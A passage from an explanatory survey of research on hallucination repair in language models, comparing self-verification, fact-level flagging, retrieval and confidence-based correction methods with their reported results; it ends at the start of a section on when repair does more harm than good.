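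These figures measure consistency, which is easier to achieve than truth. The study counts a sentence as informative if it triggers no contradiction, so a false sentence that the model always repeats counts in the method's favour. For ChatGPT and GPT-4, the researchers generated the draft at temperature 1, which allows variation, and the second version at 0, which nearly always gives the model's most probable answer. The check can therefore miss an error when that answer is wrong. Suppose the correct date for Torvald is 1948. If the model's most probable date is also 1948 but its draft says 1958, the second version will contradict the draft and reveal the error. If its most probable date is 1958, the second version will agree with a draft that says 1958, and the error will remain. It will also contradict a draft that says 1948, and the repair may then delete a true claim.

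Mündler and colleagues acknowledge that models can generate incorrect content consistently. Taking more samples would not expose an error that appears in all of them.

### Reading the input and the draft separately

So far, the second answer has mostly come from the model's memory. TIGER, the repair system by Zhao and colleagues, deals with faithfulness errors in text about images, audio and video, where looking at the input again can provide evidence. A single model, whose weights stay fixed, writes the text, extracts the facts and makes the repairs.

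The model first lists what it observes in the input as triples, such as (car, is, red). In a separate prompt, without the input, it breaks its draft into triples of the same form. A small text-comparison model then scores how similar the subjects, relations and objects are, from 0 to 1. A claim's support, *s*, starts as the average of these three similarities for its best match among the observed facts. Its conflict, *c*, is high when an observed fact has the same subject and relation but a different object. If *a*, *b* and *o* are the similarities of the subjects, relations and objects, then:

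*c* = ½(*a* + *b*)(1 − *o*)

Support and conflict then go into the risk formula given earlier, (1 − *s*) + λ*c*.

Suppose a picture contains two trucks and the draft says three. The subjects and relations match perfectly, and the similarity of "two" and "three" is, say, 0.4. Support is then 0.8, which is misleadingly high because two of the three parts agree. Conflict is 0.6. With λ at 0.5, the setting for image descriptions, the risk is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Without the conflict term, the risk would be only 0.2, and TIGER could leave the error in place because it stops repairing once every remaining claim has a risk below 0.3.

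TIGER also counts support from other claims about the same object, reduced by 30% per link. This protects true claims when the model has overlooked a detail in the picture, but it could also protect a false claim about an object that is in the picture. For image descriptions, the model then receives the picture, the draft and the riskiest fifth of the claims, and rewrites those claims, repeating this for up to five rounds. TIGER therefore hides the draft while the model reads the picture but shows it during the repair.

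To see which parts of the design mattered, Zhao and colleagues compared TIGER with simpler versions on everyday photographs. The table gives the share of descriptions that mentioned an object absent from the picture:

| Model | No repair | Feedback written with picture and draft in view | Separate extraction, feedback in prose | Separate extraction and risk ranking (TIGER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
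| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 7.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.0% | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0% | 10.5% | 5.1% | 5.0% |

Feedback written with everything in view increased errors for Qwen and Claude, made no difference for GPT-5.5 and reduced errors for Gemini. Extracting the claims separately worked better than this feedback for all four models, but for Qwen it only offset the increase in errors. Ranking the claims by risk then produced most of GPT-5.5's improvement and almost none of Claude's. Qwen's results varied by nearly a point between runs, so its one-point changes are weak evidence.

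Separate extraction also changes the task from writing prose to listing facts. In one test picture, a wakeboarder holds a tow rope and no boat is visible. Qwen's ordinary description added a boat, but its list of facts described the rope as leading to an unseen source. Across a set of pictures chosen to elicit this kind of error, listing facts reduced it by a factor of about 2.6. That comparison involved no draft, so part of the benefit of separate extraction may come from the list format.

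Further ablations with Qwen removed one component at a time. The share of descriptions with an absent object rose from 5.0% to 5.8% without the conflict term and to 6.3% without borrowed support. It reached 6.5% when the model received all the observed facts and rewrote the whole description instead of repairing selected claims. Gains were proportionally smaller for audio, where the unsupported share of mentioned sound events fell from 80.3% to 75.7%. For video, the rate at which the model accepted false details fell from 1.5% to 1.0%. The full system took 199 seconds per photograph, about five times as long as a description without repair.

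### Reasoning with the draft in view

In *HalluClean* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026), the model can see the draft throughout. It plans how to check the text, carries out the plan step by step, and gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the text contains a hallucination. If the verdict is yes, the model rewrites the text using its own analysis.

They tested it mainly with GPT-3.5-turbo on errors from existing benchmarks, so the model was not repairing its own drafts. They also ran ChatProtect, the tool by Mündler and colleagues, with the same model. GPT-4o-mini judged how many hallucinations were gone after revision, and a separate measure checked whether each revision was close in meaning to a reference text:

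| Method | Question answering: removed | Question answering: close to reference | Summaries: removed | Summaries: close to reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict, then revision | 20.5% | 12.0% | 14.5% | 7.0% |
| ChatProtect | 38.0% | 24.0% | 23.0% | 22.5% |
| HalluClean | 72.5% | 25.5% | 59.5% | 59.0% |

On questions, HalluClean removed nearly twice as many hallucinations as ChatProtect but produced hardly more good answers. Many of its revisions seem to have replaced or removed a false answer without finding the right one, and missing knowledge would limit any method in this way. Summaries come with a source document that contains the right facts, and the two percentages are almost equal for them. However, closeness to a reference is a lenient test for a summary, because one wrong name in a long text barely changes the score.

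HalluClean detected more hallucinations than a direct verdict did, but it also wrongly flagged many correct answers. On question answering, it raised the F1 score for detection from 33.5% to 67.8%, but raised accuracy only from 59.3% to 66.5%. These scores imply that, in every 100 answers, HalluClean caught about 25 more hallucinations and wrongly flagged about 18 more correct answers.

### How much of the gain comes from separation?

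HalluClean shows that a model can find many more errors even when the draft is visible, so separation cannot be the only reason structured checking works. *VeriHarness* (2026), which describes a system for checking long tasks, lists other ways a model can usefully check its own output: comparing several attempts can reveal disagreements, asking a narrow question can focus the check on one claim, and looking at a specific part of a source can find evidence the first attempt missed. The methods above combine these techniques with separation. Chain-of-Verification asks narrow questions, Mündler and colleagues compare two attempts, and TIGER checks the picture again.

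Comparisons that change little else suggest that checking claims apart from the draft helps, though usually modestly. Hiding the draft added 2.9 points to the factual precision of Llama 65B's biographies. In TIGER, separate extraction lowered the error rate by between 0.2 and 5.4 points compared with feedback written in full view of the draft, though the list format may account for some of that. The larger gains often came from the next step, in which the system explicitly compared the two answers or chose which claims to rewrite.

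The survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) says separate answering is meant to reduce dependence on the draft's wording. The model still answers from the same memory, however. A cleaner test would compare a current model's results with the draft visible and with it hidden, keeping the questions, comparison step and amount of computing the same. None of these studies ran that test on factual errors in a 2026 model's own long answers.

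## If someone else flags the false claims, can the model fix them?

If a model fails to repair its drafts mainly because it misses its own errors, a reviewer who marks those errors should solve most of the problem. The early evidence for this, from 2023, comes from reasoning puzzles, where a model can go back to the question and work out the right answer.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 Unicorn to tasks such as sorting words alphabetically. People marked the first wrong step in each solution, if there was one, except in one task, where a program marked most of the solutions. Five language models were much worse at this. The best, GPT-4, gave the right location, or correctly reported no mistake, in 52.9% of cases.

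To test repair separately, the researchers used the true locations. They cut PaLM 2's solution just before its first mistake, had the model try that step up to eight times to get a different version, and let it continue from there. For comparison, they also restarted solutions from a random step:

| Task | Wrong answers corrected: true location | Wrong answers corrected: random location | Right answers spoiled: true location | Right answers spoiled: random location |
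|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

When the model was given the true location of a mistake, it corrected 1.7 to 3.5 times as many answers as when it was given a random location, but most wrong answers stayed wrong. Some right answers also became wrong, because a solution can contain a mistaken step and still reach the right answer. On the shuffled objects task, Tyen and colleagues calculate that the procedure would raise a starting accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower a starting accuracy of 99% to 92.8%.

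These results come from a 2023 model and don't apply well to facts. The model has to recall the year Agnes Torvald joined the University of Bergen, so a "different" step could equally be 1948, 1949 or 1961.

### Clinical answers with the errors marked

The most direct test on hallucinations is the clinical experiment by Jang and colleagues, in which Gemma-4-31B-it flagged false claims in four models' explanations and each model then answered again. The models were GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, all with their reasoning modes off, and each handled 200 items in each of three tasks. Two of the tasks were the exam questions and the questions about discharge notes. In the third, the model compared a patient's discharge summary with the hospital's record, listed the unsupported passages and gave its reasons.

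The repair prompt repeated the task, listed the flagged statements with their error types, and included an instruction not to repeat them. Flags for factual contradictions included the refuting passage, but flags for errors about a patient's records did not, since the model already had the records. Flags for fabrications, which were claims that the references could neither confirm nor refute, contained only a note that no support had been found.

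The table gives the share of claims with each error before and after repair. The change is in percentage points, with its 95% interval in brackets:

| Error and model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual contradictions: GPT-5.4-mini | 4.2% | 2.0% | −2.3 (−3.2 to −1.4) |
| Factual contradictions: DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 5.6% | 3.8% | −1.8 (−2.9 to −0.6) |
| Factual contradictions: Qwen3-32B | 9.0% | 7.2% | −1.7 (−3.2 to −0.3) |
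| Factual contradictions: Llama-3.2-3B | 14.0% | 12.6% | −1.4 (−3.5 to +0.6) |
| Fabrications: GPT-5.4-mini | 11.0% | 7.4% | −3.7 (−5.0 to −2.4) |
| Fabrications: DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 14.7% | 12.3% | −2.4 (−3.9 to −0.9) |
| Fabrications: Qwen3-32B | 14.3% | 14.3% | 0.0 (−1.4 to +1.4) |
| Fabrications: Llama-3.2-3B | 15.8% | 17.0% | +1.2 (−0.5 to +3.0) |
| Contradictions of the records: GPT-5.4-mini | 7.3% | 5.7% | −1.6 (−2.5 to −0.9) |
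| Contradictions of the records: DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 5.0% | 3.6% | −1.3 (−2.2 to −0.5) |
| Contradictions of the records: Qwen3-32B | 6.4% | 6.1% | −0.3 (−1.2 to +0.8) |
| Contradictions of the records: Llama-3.2-3B | 19.0% | 20.2% | +1.2 (−1.5 to +3.7) |

GPT-5.4-mini cut its factual contradictions by 53%, its fabrications by 33% and its contradictions of the records by 22%. DeepSeek reduced them by 31%, 16% and 27%. Qwen measurably reduced only its factual contradictions, by 19%, and Llama did not measurably improve on any of the three.

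On factual contradictions, the two weaker models had similar estimated gains, 1.4 points for Llama and 1.7 for Qwen. Only Llama's interval includes zero, but it is also wider, so this is poor evidence that Qwen made better use of the flags. The evidence that Llama and GPT-5.4-mini differ on fabrications is much stronger, because their intervals are far apart.

All four models fixed a larger share of the factual contradictions than of the other errors. Factual contradictions were also the only errors for which the flag quoted evidence. The quoted evidence may well be why the models did better on them, but the errors also differ in kind, and the records task and the exam questions differ in difficulty.

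### New errors in the rewrite

These rates are net figures. Jang and colleagues counted old and new errors separately for one other kind of error, pairs of claims within an explanation that contradict each other.

Llama responded well to these flags. In the explanations whose prompts listed such pairs, the number of pairs fell from 40 to 6 after the rewrite. But Llama also introduced 29 new pairs while rewriting 180 explanations to fix other errors, or 0.16 per explanation, compared with 0.10 for Qwen, 0.08 for DeepSeek and 0.06 for GPT-5.4-mini. On the discharge-note questions, Llama's total rose from 17 pairs to 25. No model's overall rate of self-contradiction changed measurably.

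So Llama does not ignore all flags. It may have avoided many of the flagged factual claims too, but replaced them with new false ones, which the net rates would not show. The design makes this more likely because the models were not given their earlier explanations, so they rewrote everything, including the parts that had been right. A small model that changed only the flagged claims might do better than Llama did here.

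### How far to trust the gains

The experiment has no control in which the models answered again without flags, so it probably overstates how much the flags help. Only explanations with a flagged error went back to the model. Suppose a model makes an error in half its answers by chance. If it redoes just those answers without feedback, half of the new versions will be clean, and the share with an error will fall from 50% to 25%. Real errors are less random, but part of GPT-5.4-mini's improvement could come from having a second attempt.

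The models also wrote their first answers at temperature 0.7 and their rewrites at 0, so the change in temperature, and not just the flags, could explain some of the improvement. The failures are therefore more convincing than the successes. Llama retried only the answers it had got wrong, with the errors listed, and still did not measurably improve.

Another limit is that Gemma both flagged the claims and scored the rewrites, so a model got credit for any rewrite Gemma passed, even when Gemma was wrong. Two of the researchers labelled 150 factual claims and 100 claims about patient records by hand, and they agreed with each other on only 64% of each set. After allowing for chance, Gemma agreed with them at least as well as they agreed with each other, so it is a fair substitute for a human checker, although human checkers often disagree on this task.

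The fabrication label is the weakest because it covers any claim that neither a human-written explanation of the answer nor passages retrieved from a medical library could settle. A true but obscure statement therefore counts as a fabrication, and a model that drops it appears to have improved. Jang and colleagues treat their fabrication rates as upper limits for this reason.

### Flagging a fact or a whole sentence

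In the clinical test, every flag identified a single claim or a pair of claims. Many detection systems are less precise and mark a whole sentence. If a verifier flags "She joined the University of Bergen in 1958", the model has to guess whether the university or the year is wrong, and may change the correct one.

In *FactSelfCheck*, Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) compared flagging individual facts with flagging whole sentences in biographies written by GPT-3. To flag facts, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct broke each biography into facts such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure) and checked each one against other versions of the biography. The system flagged a fact if more than 30% of those versions did not support it. To flag sentences, the same model ran SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method that compares whole sentences with the other versions.

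GPT-4o did the repairs from memory, so this was not self-repair. It received the biography alone, the biography with a list of suspect sentences, or the biography with a list of suspect facts. GPT-4o then also judged the results, with the subject's Wikipedia entry as the reference:

| Flags given to GPT-4o | Supported sentences | Unsupported sentences | Refused to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 74% | 4% |
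| Suspect sentences | 25% | 70% | 5% |
| Suspect facts | 31% | 64% | 5% |

Sentence flags raised the supported share by 10.6% relative to no flags, and fact flags raised it by 35.5%. The two methods were about equally good at identifying false sentences, so better detection is probably not the main reason for the difference. But the fact-level method was clearly better at picking out the false facts, which is the information needed for a repair.

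Even with the better flags, almost two-thirds of the sentences remained unsupported. The flags missed some errors, and GPT-4o had no source to consult when correcting the others. Sawczyn and colleagues set both detection thresholds to the values that worked best on these same biographies, which makes the flags look more accurate than they would on new text. They also don't report a score for the original biographies, so the results rank the three kinds of repair but don't show how much any of them improved GPT-3's text.

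### Adding a reason to the flag

A flag can also include the type of error or an explanation of why the claim is wrong. *HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested these additions on questions about images, including diagrams, street scenes and printed text. Most of the errors were faithfulness errors, where the answer did not match the picture, but some were mistakes in calculation or background knowledge. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and the older LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote answers and revised them over four rounds. The verifier was HalluScope-8B, which the researchers made by training the same Qwen model to diagnose errors.

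The simplest feedback told the model that its answer was incorrect and asked it to try again. The next kind listed the suspect passages, and a third added a label such as "object" or "calculation error". In the fullest version, HalluScope-8B wrote one to three sentences on what was wrong, why, and how to correct it. The researchers measured accuracy on 733 questions and, on a separate set of 1,004 images, the share of descriptions containing a hallucination:

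| Feedback | Qwen: correct answers | Qwen: descriptions with a hallucination | LLaVA: descriptions with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 54.2% | 33.3% |
| "Incorrect, try again" | 76.8% | 64.4% | 33.3% |
| Suspect passages | 77.6% | 53.1% | 30.4% |
| Suspect passages and error types | 79.4% | 54.2% | 28.3% |
| Written explanation | 81.2% | 52.9% | 20.5% |

Both models gave more correct answers as the feedback became more detailed, and LLaVA's accuracy rose from 33.0% to 50.3% with full explanations. But about two-thirds of Qwen's gain came from simply being told to try again. Jin and colleagues describe the experiment as giving feedback on incorrect answers. If only those answers went back to the model, it had no chance to change right answers to wrong ones, so accuracy could hardly fall, as in the earlier studies that used an answer key.

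For image descriptions, the same bare instruction raised the share of Qwen's outputs that contained a hallucination by ten percentage points. A description usually contains many correct details, and a model told only that something is wrong has no guide to which ones to keep. Pointing out where the errors were prevented this increase, but even with full explanations, Qwen did only 1.3 points better than with no feedback.

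LLaVA gained far more. Its share of descriptions with a hallucination fell by 12.8 percentage points, and it still mentioned about as many of the objects actually in the pictures. In the clinical result, by contrast, the weakest model gained least. One possible reason is that HalluScope-8B was much better than LLaVA at recognizing what was in the pictures but was only a modified version of Qwen, so its explanations gave LLaVA more new information than they gave Qwen. Three people rated 50 of the explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. The average scores were 4.6 for basing the reasoning on the picture, 3.7 for identifying the cause of the error and 3.4 for useful advice on correcting it.

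### Specific feedback on longer answers

*REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of revision with and without specific feedback, tests the overall quality of answers, not just their factual accuracy. It gave 34 models 1,000 hard problems from 11 fields, including mathematics, law and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, and an answer passes only if it satisfies all of them. GPT-4.1 marked the answers and matched human judgements 90% of the time in a separate check.

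Each model wrote a first answer and could revise it four times. In one version, the model decided for itself what to improve. In another, its prompt listed the checklist items it had failed, reworded as instructions that began "The response should". For two models, the researchers also tried a version between these, which supplied the whole checklist without saying which items the answer had failed:

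| Model | First answer | No feedback | Whole checklist | Failed items listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | not tested | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | not tested | 79.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | not tested | 30.1% |

Without feedback, no model gained more than 2.6 points. When told which items they had failed, most large models passed more than half of the problems. Small models gained less, and a one-billion-parameter Llama's score rose only from 0% to 1.8%.

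Marking the failures accounts for only part of the gain. Seeing the whole checklist raised Gemini's score 46 points above that of its first answer, and knowing which criteria it had failed added another 19. The benchmark is therefore an optimistic guide to repairing hallucinations. Language models drafted most of the checklists from reference answers and were told to ask about specific knowledge and intermediate conclusions, so some items probably give away part of the solution. A checklist item such as "The response should say that Torvald joined in 1948" would help a model much more than a flag on the wrong year, 1958.

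Lee and colleagues also tried giving models feedback on half of the checklist. The models handled those items well but still struggled with the others. A repairer will therefore probably leave in any false claims the verifier misses, so a repair system should not rely on flagging a few errors to get the rest fixed.

### What the model must still bring

The word "flag" covers very different amounts of help. In Torvald's case, each fuller version leaves the repairer with less to do:

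| Content of the flag | What the repairer must still do |
|---|---|
| The biography contains an error | Find the error, then correct or delete it |
| The sentence about Bergen is wrong | Work out which part is wrong, then correct or delete it |
| The year 1958 is wrong | Recall the right year or delete the date |
| The year 1958 is wrong, and a biographical dictionary gives 1948 | Replace the year and leave the rest alone |

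Only the last version supplies the missing fact. With the third, a model that cannot supply 1948 itself can still make the biography accurate by deleting the date, which requires no knowledge of Torvald.

A model can remove a fabrication by leaving it out, and the prompt told Qwen and Llama not to repeat the flagged claims, but neither lowered its fabrication rate. Unless both ignored the flags, which seems unlikely given how they handled the contradictions they were shown, they must have added about as many unsupported claims as they removed. Knowing the correct facts would not prevent this, because a model must also be able to change one claim without inventing another. If it can't, a system can limit its edits to the flagged words or have a stronger model do the rewriting.

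## Can a model correct a claim when it lacks the right fact?

A flag on the year 1958 marks an error in Agnes Torvald's biography without supplying the right year, 1948. What an honest repair looks like depends on where the model can find that year:

| Where the right year is | Honest repair |
|---|---|
| In the model's memory, although it wrote 1958 | Change 1958 to 1948 |
| In a source in the prompt, such as a biographical dictionary | Copy 1948 from the source |
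| In neither | Delete the year or say that it is uncertain |

If a model has no way to find the right year, guessing 1951 replaces one hallucination with another. Deleting the wrong year makes the biography accurate, but less informative than it could be if the model could have recalled the right one. Choosing the right repair is difficult because the same confident sentence about 1958 can appear in all three situations.

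### Forgotten facts and missing facts

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose a test for whether a model has a fact that it failed to use. They repeat the question with different wording, instructions and randomness settings, but without hints. If any version produces the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. If every version fails and the model never expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation, and correcting it probably requires outside information or more training. About ten paraphrases gave nearly the same labels as 30. They also re-evaluated existing methods on two models, and attempts at correction worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations.

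The test requires an answer key, so it is more useful to researchers than to a deployed system. It is also easy to pass, because one right answer is enough. For the typical semantic illusion, a Gemma model answered correctly on only about 17% of the paraphrases and a Llama model on 13%. A model trying to repair a claim with accuracy that low would occasionally produce 1948 among many wrong years, with no obvious way to tell which one to keep.

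Strong models often seem unable to recall facts they have stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the article up to the point where the fact appeared and had it supply the missing name or date. To check whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the article. Two followed the article's direction (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reversed it (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). A model passed the recall test only if it answered each of the four questions correctly more than half the time.

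The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they answered without reasoning first. When models built for reasoning did reason first, they recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had missed, but no more than 20% of the facts they had not stored. So when a claim about something in Wikipedia is flagged, it is often worth having a strong model reason before it deletes the claim, or asking it the question separately from the draft.

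Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read pages but could directly recall only 63.3% of those. Models also did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, except when Calderon and colleagues offered a choice of answers. A model repairing text might therefore recognise a name in a list even if it can't produce the name itself, although Calderon and colleagues did not test this as a repair method.

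### Correcting doubtful claims with confident ones

If the model has the right fact, the rest of its answer might help it to recall it. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Level Confidence Calibration and Self-Correction*, built a method called ConFix on this idea:

1. A model such as GPT-4 splits the answer into atomic claims, and the generator rates its confidence in each. It can state a number, judge the claim true or false so that the probability of "True" serves as the rating, or write several more answers to see whether they agree with the claim.
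2. ConFix averages these ratings. Claims at or above the average become reference facts, and those below it become candidates for correction.
3. The generator picks out the parts of a doubtful claim that could be wrong, such as a name or date, and rewrites only those parts with the reference facts in its prompt. It can also reply that there is no error.
4. The generator rates the new claim. ConFix accepts the change if confidence has risen. Otherwise it tries again, up to a fixed limit, and then keeps the original.

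In Torvald's biography, the model might have high confidence that she was a Norwegian geologist and low confidence that she joined the university in 1958. The high-confidence claims could help it recall the correct year, 1948, but none of them contains it. ConFix adds no new information, so it can help only if the model can already recall or infer that year.

It also assumes that the model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the claims it rates at 80%, about 80% should be true. More specifically, ConFix needs the confident claims within a single answer to be more reliable than the doubtful ones, and the calibration measure in the paper does not test this. For each answer, the measure averages the confidence of all the claims and, separately, their correctness weighted by relevance. It then sorts the *N* answers into groups by confidence and adds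 up the gaps:

error = Σ (|*B*ₖ| / *N*) × |corrₖ − confₖ|

Here |*B*ₖ| is the number of answers in group *k*, and corrₖ and confₖ are the group's average correctness and confidence. Suppose an answer contains two relevant claims, a false one with confidence 0.9 and a true one with confidence 0.1. The answer's average correctness and average confidence are both 0.5, so it looks perfectly calibrated, but ConFix would use the false claim to correct the true one.

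Yuan and colleagues tested ConFix on factuality errors in long answers, with each model repairing its own claims and GPT-4 comparing the versions before and after:

| Model | Claims revised | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 108 | 46% | 24% | 30% |
| Vicuna-13B | 83 | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| Llama-2-13B | 418 | 53% | 20% | 27% |
| Llama-2-7B | 207 | 7% | 13% | 81% |

A fifth model, Vicuna-7B, revised only two claims. The method also missed most errors. Llama-2-13B detected 31% of its false claims, the highest share, and GPT-3.5-Turbo detected 14%.

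The researchers attribute Llama-2-7B's losses to poor calibration. Its calibration error was higher than Llama-2-13B's, but on one of the two question sets the scores were close, at 0.26 and 0.24, when the models stated their confidence as a number. That difference seems too small to explain why 81% of Llama-2-7B's revisions made things worse, compared with 27% of Llama-2-13B's. The smaller model may also have been worse at rewriting.

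All five models are old, but the assumption's weakness is not specific to them. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) defines a class of errors in which a model has the right fact but gives a wrong answer with high certainty, and *HACK* (2025) finds that such errors occur consistently. ConFix would include these wrong answers in its reference facts.

### Supplying the fact

In Bronder's experiment with missing table values, Qwen3-32B changed all 33 of its unsupported answers after receiving contradicting evidence, and none after a reply without information. This is the cleanest evidence that new information, and not just another turn, can change an unsupported claim, because the two replies were identical except for one character, a code for the missing value. The codes swapped meanings between tasks, so the model could not have been reacting to a particular letter.

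In every one of these repairs, Qwen withdrew a claim by changing a named candidate to "not established", the honest response when the evidence doesn't single anyone out. Bronder did not test whether evidence would lead the model to a new positive answer, as it would have to when replacing 1958 with 1948. The result covers only one Qwen3-32B setup on artificial tasks. The Gemma 4 setup never produced the failure, so its repair rate is unknown.

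In a separate test on 64 tasks, a simple program fetched the missing value whenever the table did not support Qwen's answer. The program did not need to know whether the answer was wrong. It found 21 unsupported answers, of which 10 were wrong and 11 were right by luck. After receiving the missing values, Qwen corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept all 11 right ones.

A model can also overlook a fact that is already in its prompt. Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Guessing Without Momentum*, studied a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. They examined eight levels on which one attempt had gone much worse than another. On six of those levels, the model found a useful rule and then misread or miscalculated evidence in its own tool output.

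Researchers sampled new replies at five points where a model had made an error, and counted how often the next step matched that of a successful attempt. With the prompt unchanged, about a third matched. Adding five sentences of advice to check the evidence did not help, with 18 of 80 replies matching. Adding a computed note that stated the missed fact raised this to 54 of 80. The benefit came from the fact itself.

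The fact also has to address the mistake. At another point, two computed notes about an action that ended a level changed none of 32 replies, while a human-written correction of the model's actual claim changed 10 of 16.

Better next steps did not clearly raise game scores. Aioanei and colleagues found an average score of 19.19 in 975 games played with a package of notes and other aids, and 18.84 in 975 games played without it, a difference well within the margin of error. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the notes from that of the other aids. A long game also offers many later chances to fail, whereas correcting a date in a biography may take only one step.

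### Looking the fact up

When the fact is in neither the model's memory nor its prompt, a system can search for it. RARR, from 2022, and CRITIC, from 2023, established this approach. Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, have a single model answer a question, search Google, criticise its answer in light of the results and rewrite it, for up to three rounds. They tested ChatGPT on 500 questions from each of three collections of factual questions. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the key:

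| Method | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 51.8% | 72.9% | 32.7% |
| Answer from memory, review from memory | 55.2% | 73.5% | 33.1% |
| Answer from memory, review with search | 62.0% | 75.1% | 40.3% |
| Answer with search | 52.0% | 63.7% | 39.1% |
| Answer with search, review with search | 60.4% | 75.5% | 37.9% |

Review from memory added between 0.4 and 3.4 points, and review with search added between 2.2 and 10.2. On HotpotQA, searching before the first answer did almost as well as searching during the review, and reviewing the answer after that lowered the score by six questions out of 500. Most of the gain there seems to come from the search, not the repair. On the other two collections, the review added 8 to 12 points even when the model had already searched, so checking the evidence again helped.

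A model that relies on search results can replace a correct claim with a false one. In one RARR example from Gao and colleagues, a draft correctly stated that the series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC. The search found a page inviting viewers to watch it on MeTV, a channel that shows reruns. PaLM then changed NBC to MeTV, which matched the evidence but made the claim false.

Vladika and colleagues ran RARR as well as Chain-of-Verification on their 819 news summaries, again with GPT-4o-mini as the repairer. Excerpts from Google had raised the factuality score of Chain-of-Verification, but they lowered RARR's:

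| Where RARR got its evidence | Factuality score (of 100) | Estimated chance of contradicting the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini's memory | 62 | 40% |
| Google excerpts | 56 | 32% |
| Bing excerpts | 60 | 35% |
| Passages from full articles found with Google | 51 | 30% |
| The original news article | 67 | 19% |

For the second measure, a smaller model compared each revision with a correct summary, and by that measure search did help. Vladika and colleagues conclude that correcting factual errors requires external search, but RARR's mixed results only weakly support this. Revisions based on the original article scored best on both measures, which suggests that the right source matters more than more text. Passages from full articles were often irrelevant, while the short excerpts stayed closer to the question. The study reports no scores for the summaries before repair, so it ranks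 the sources of evidence without showing how much any of them improved the text.

### When other claims depend on the wrong one

Having the right fact may not be enough to repair an answer if other claims in it depend on the wrong one. Another draft that RARR edited said that Homer Simpson has five fingers and therefore needs only one hand to count to five. RARR corrected the number to four but left the conclusion unchanged, so it was now false.

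Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested what happens when the model rewrites everything after the correction. They asked GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-27B and ALLaM-2-7B 200 obscure factual questions and kept 111 answers in which a false fact led to further claims. They then cut each answer at its first false fact, inserted the correct one and had the same model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, excluding cases in which the model refused to continue.

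Inserting a different false fact worked just as well as correcting the first error, so the result is not strong evidence for correction. Among the 97 answers where the model continued in both conditions, later errors appeared in 45% after the correct fact and 39% after the false one, a difference that could easily be chance. Sadi and colleagues suggest that any substitution may interrupt a chain of elaboration, or that some of the later errors had nothing to do with the first. Their selection of answers probably matters too, because they kept only those in which further claims followed from the error. A second attempt alone would therefore probably have reduced the errors, as in the clinical experiment.

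The result points to a risk in how a repair system measures its corrections. If the system counted only the errors after a correction, it would rate a new false date as highly as the true one.

The models also seemed to lack the facts. When the researchers asked each question again on its own, only 2 of the 111 answers were right. This is much lower than the recovery rates for Wikipedia facts, but the questions were obscure, the models had already got them wrong once, and the researchers retried each question only once, in one new wording. The models may have stored some of the facts but failed to retrieve them. Also, 72 of the 111 answers came from one small model, ALLaM-2-7B.

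### When the fact is nowhere to be found

If a model can't find the right year in memory or through search, it should delete 1958 or express doubt. RARR often left a claim unchanged when its search found nothing about it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that some of these claims were hallucinations it should have removed. This is one reason support remained low after the repair. For PaLM's own answers to factual questions, the share of sentences that the evidence fully supported rose only from 35% to 43%.

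Deleting every unsupported claim could remove true ones, because a search can miss the evidence for them, as the search of the biographical dictionary did for Torvald's textbook. Expressing doubt keeps the claim but warns the reader. For this reason, Kim and colleagues do not count openly uncertain answers as hallucinations, even when they are wrong.

A vaguer claim can still be false. If the model's only clue is its false memory of 1958, it may write that Torvald joined "in the late 1950s", which is also false. It could instead write "She joined the University of Bergen" or say that the date is uncertain, and either statement would be true whatever the year.

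## When does repair do more harm than good?

A repair system removes false claims, but it also rewrites correct claims that the verifier flags by mistake. Whether repair makes the answer more accurate depends on which happens more often, and therefore on how accurate the draft was.

### The break-even point

Five rates determine the result:

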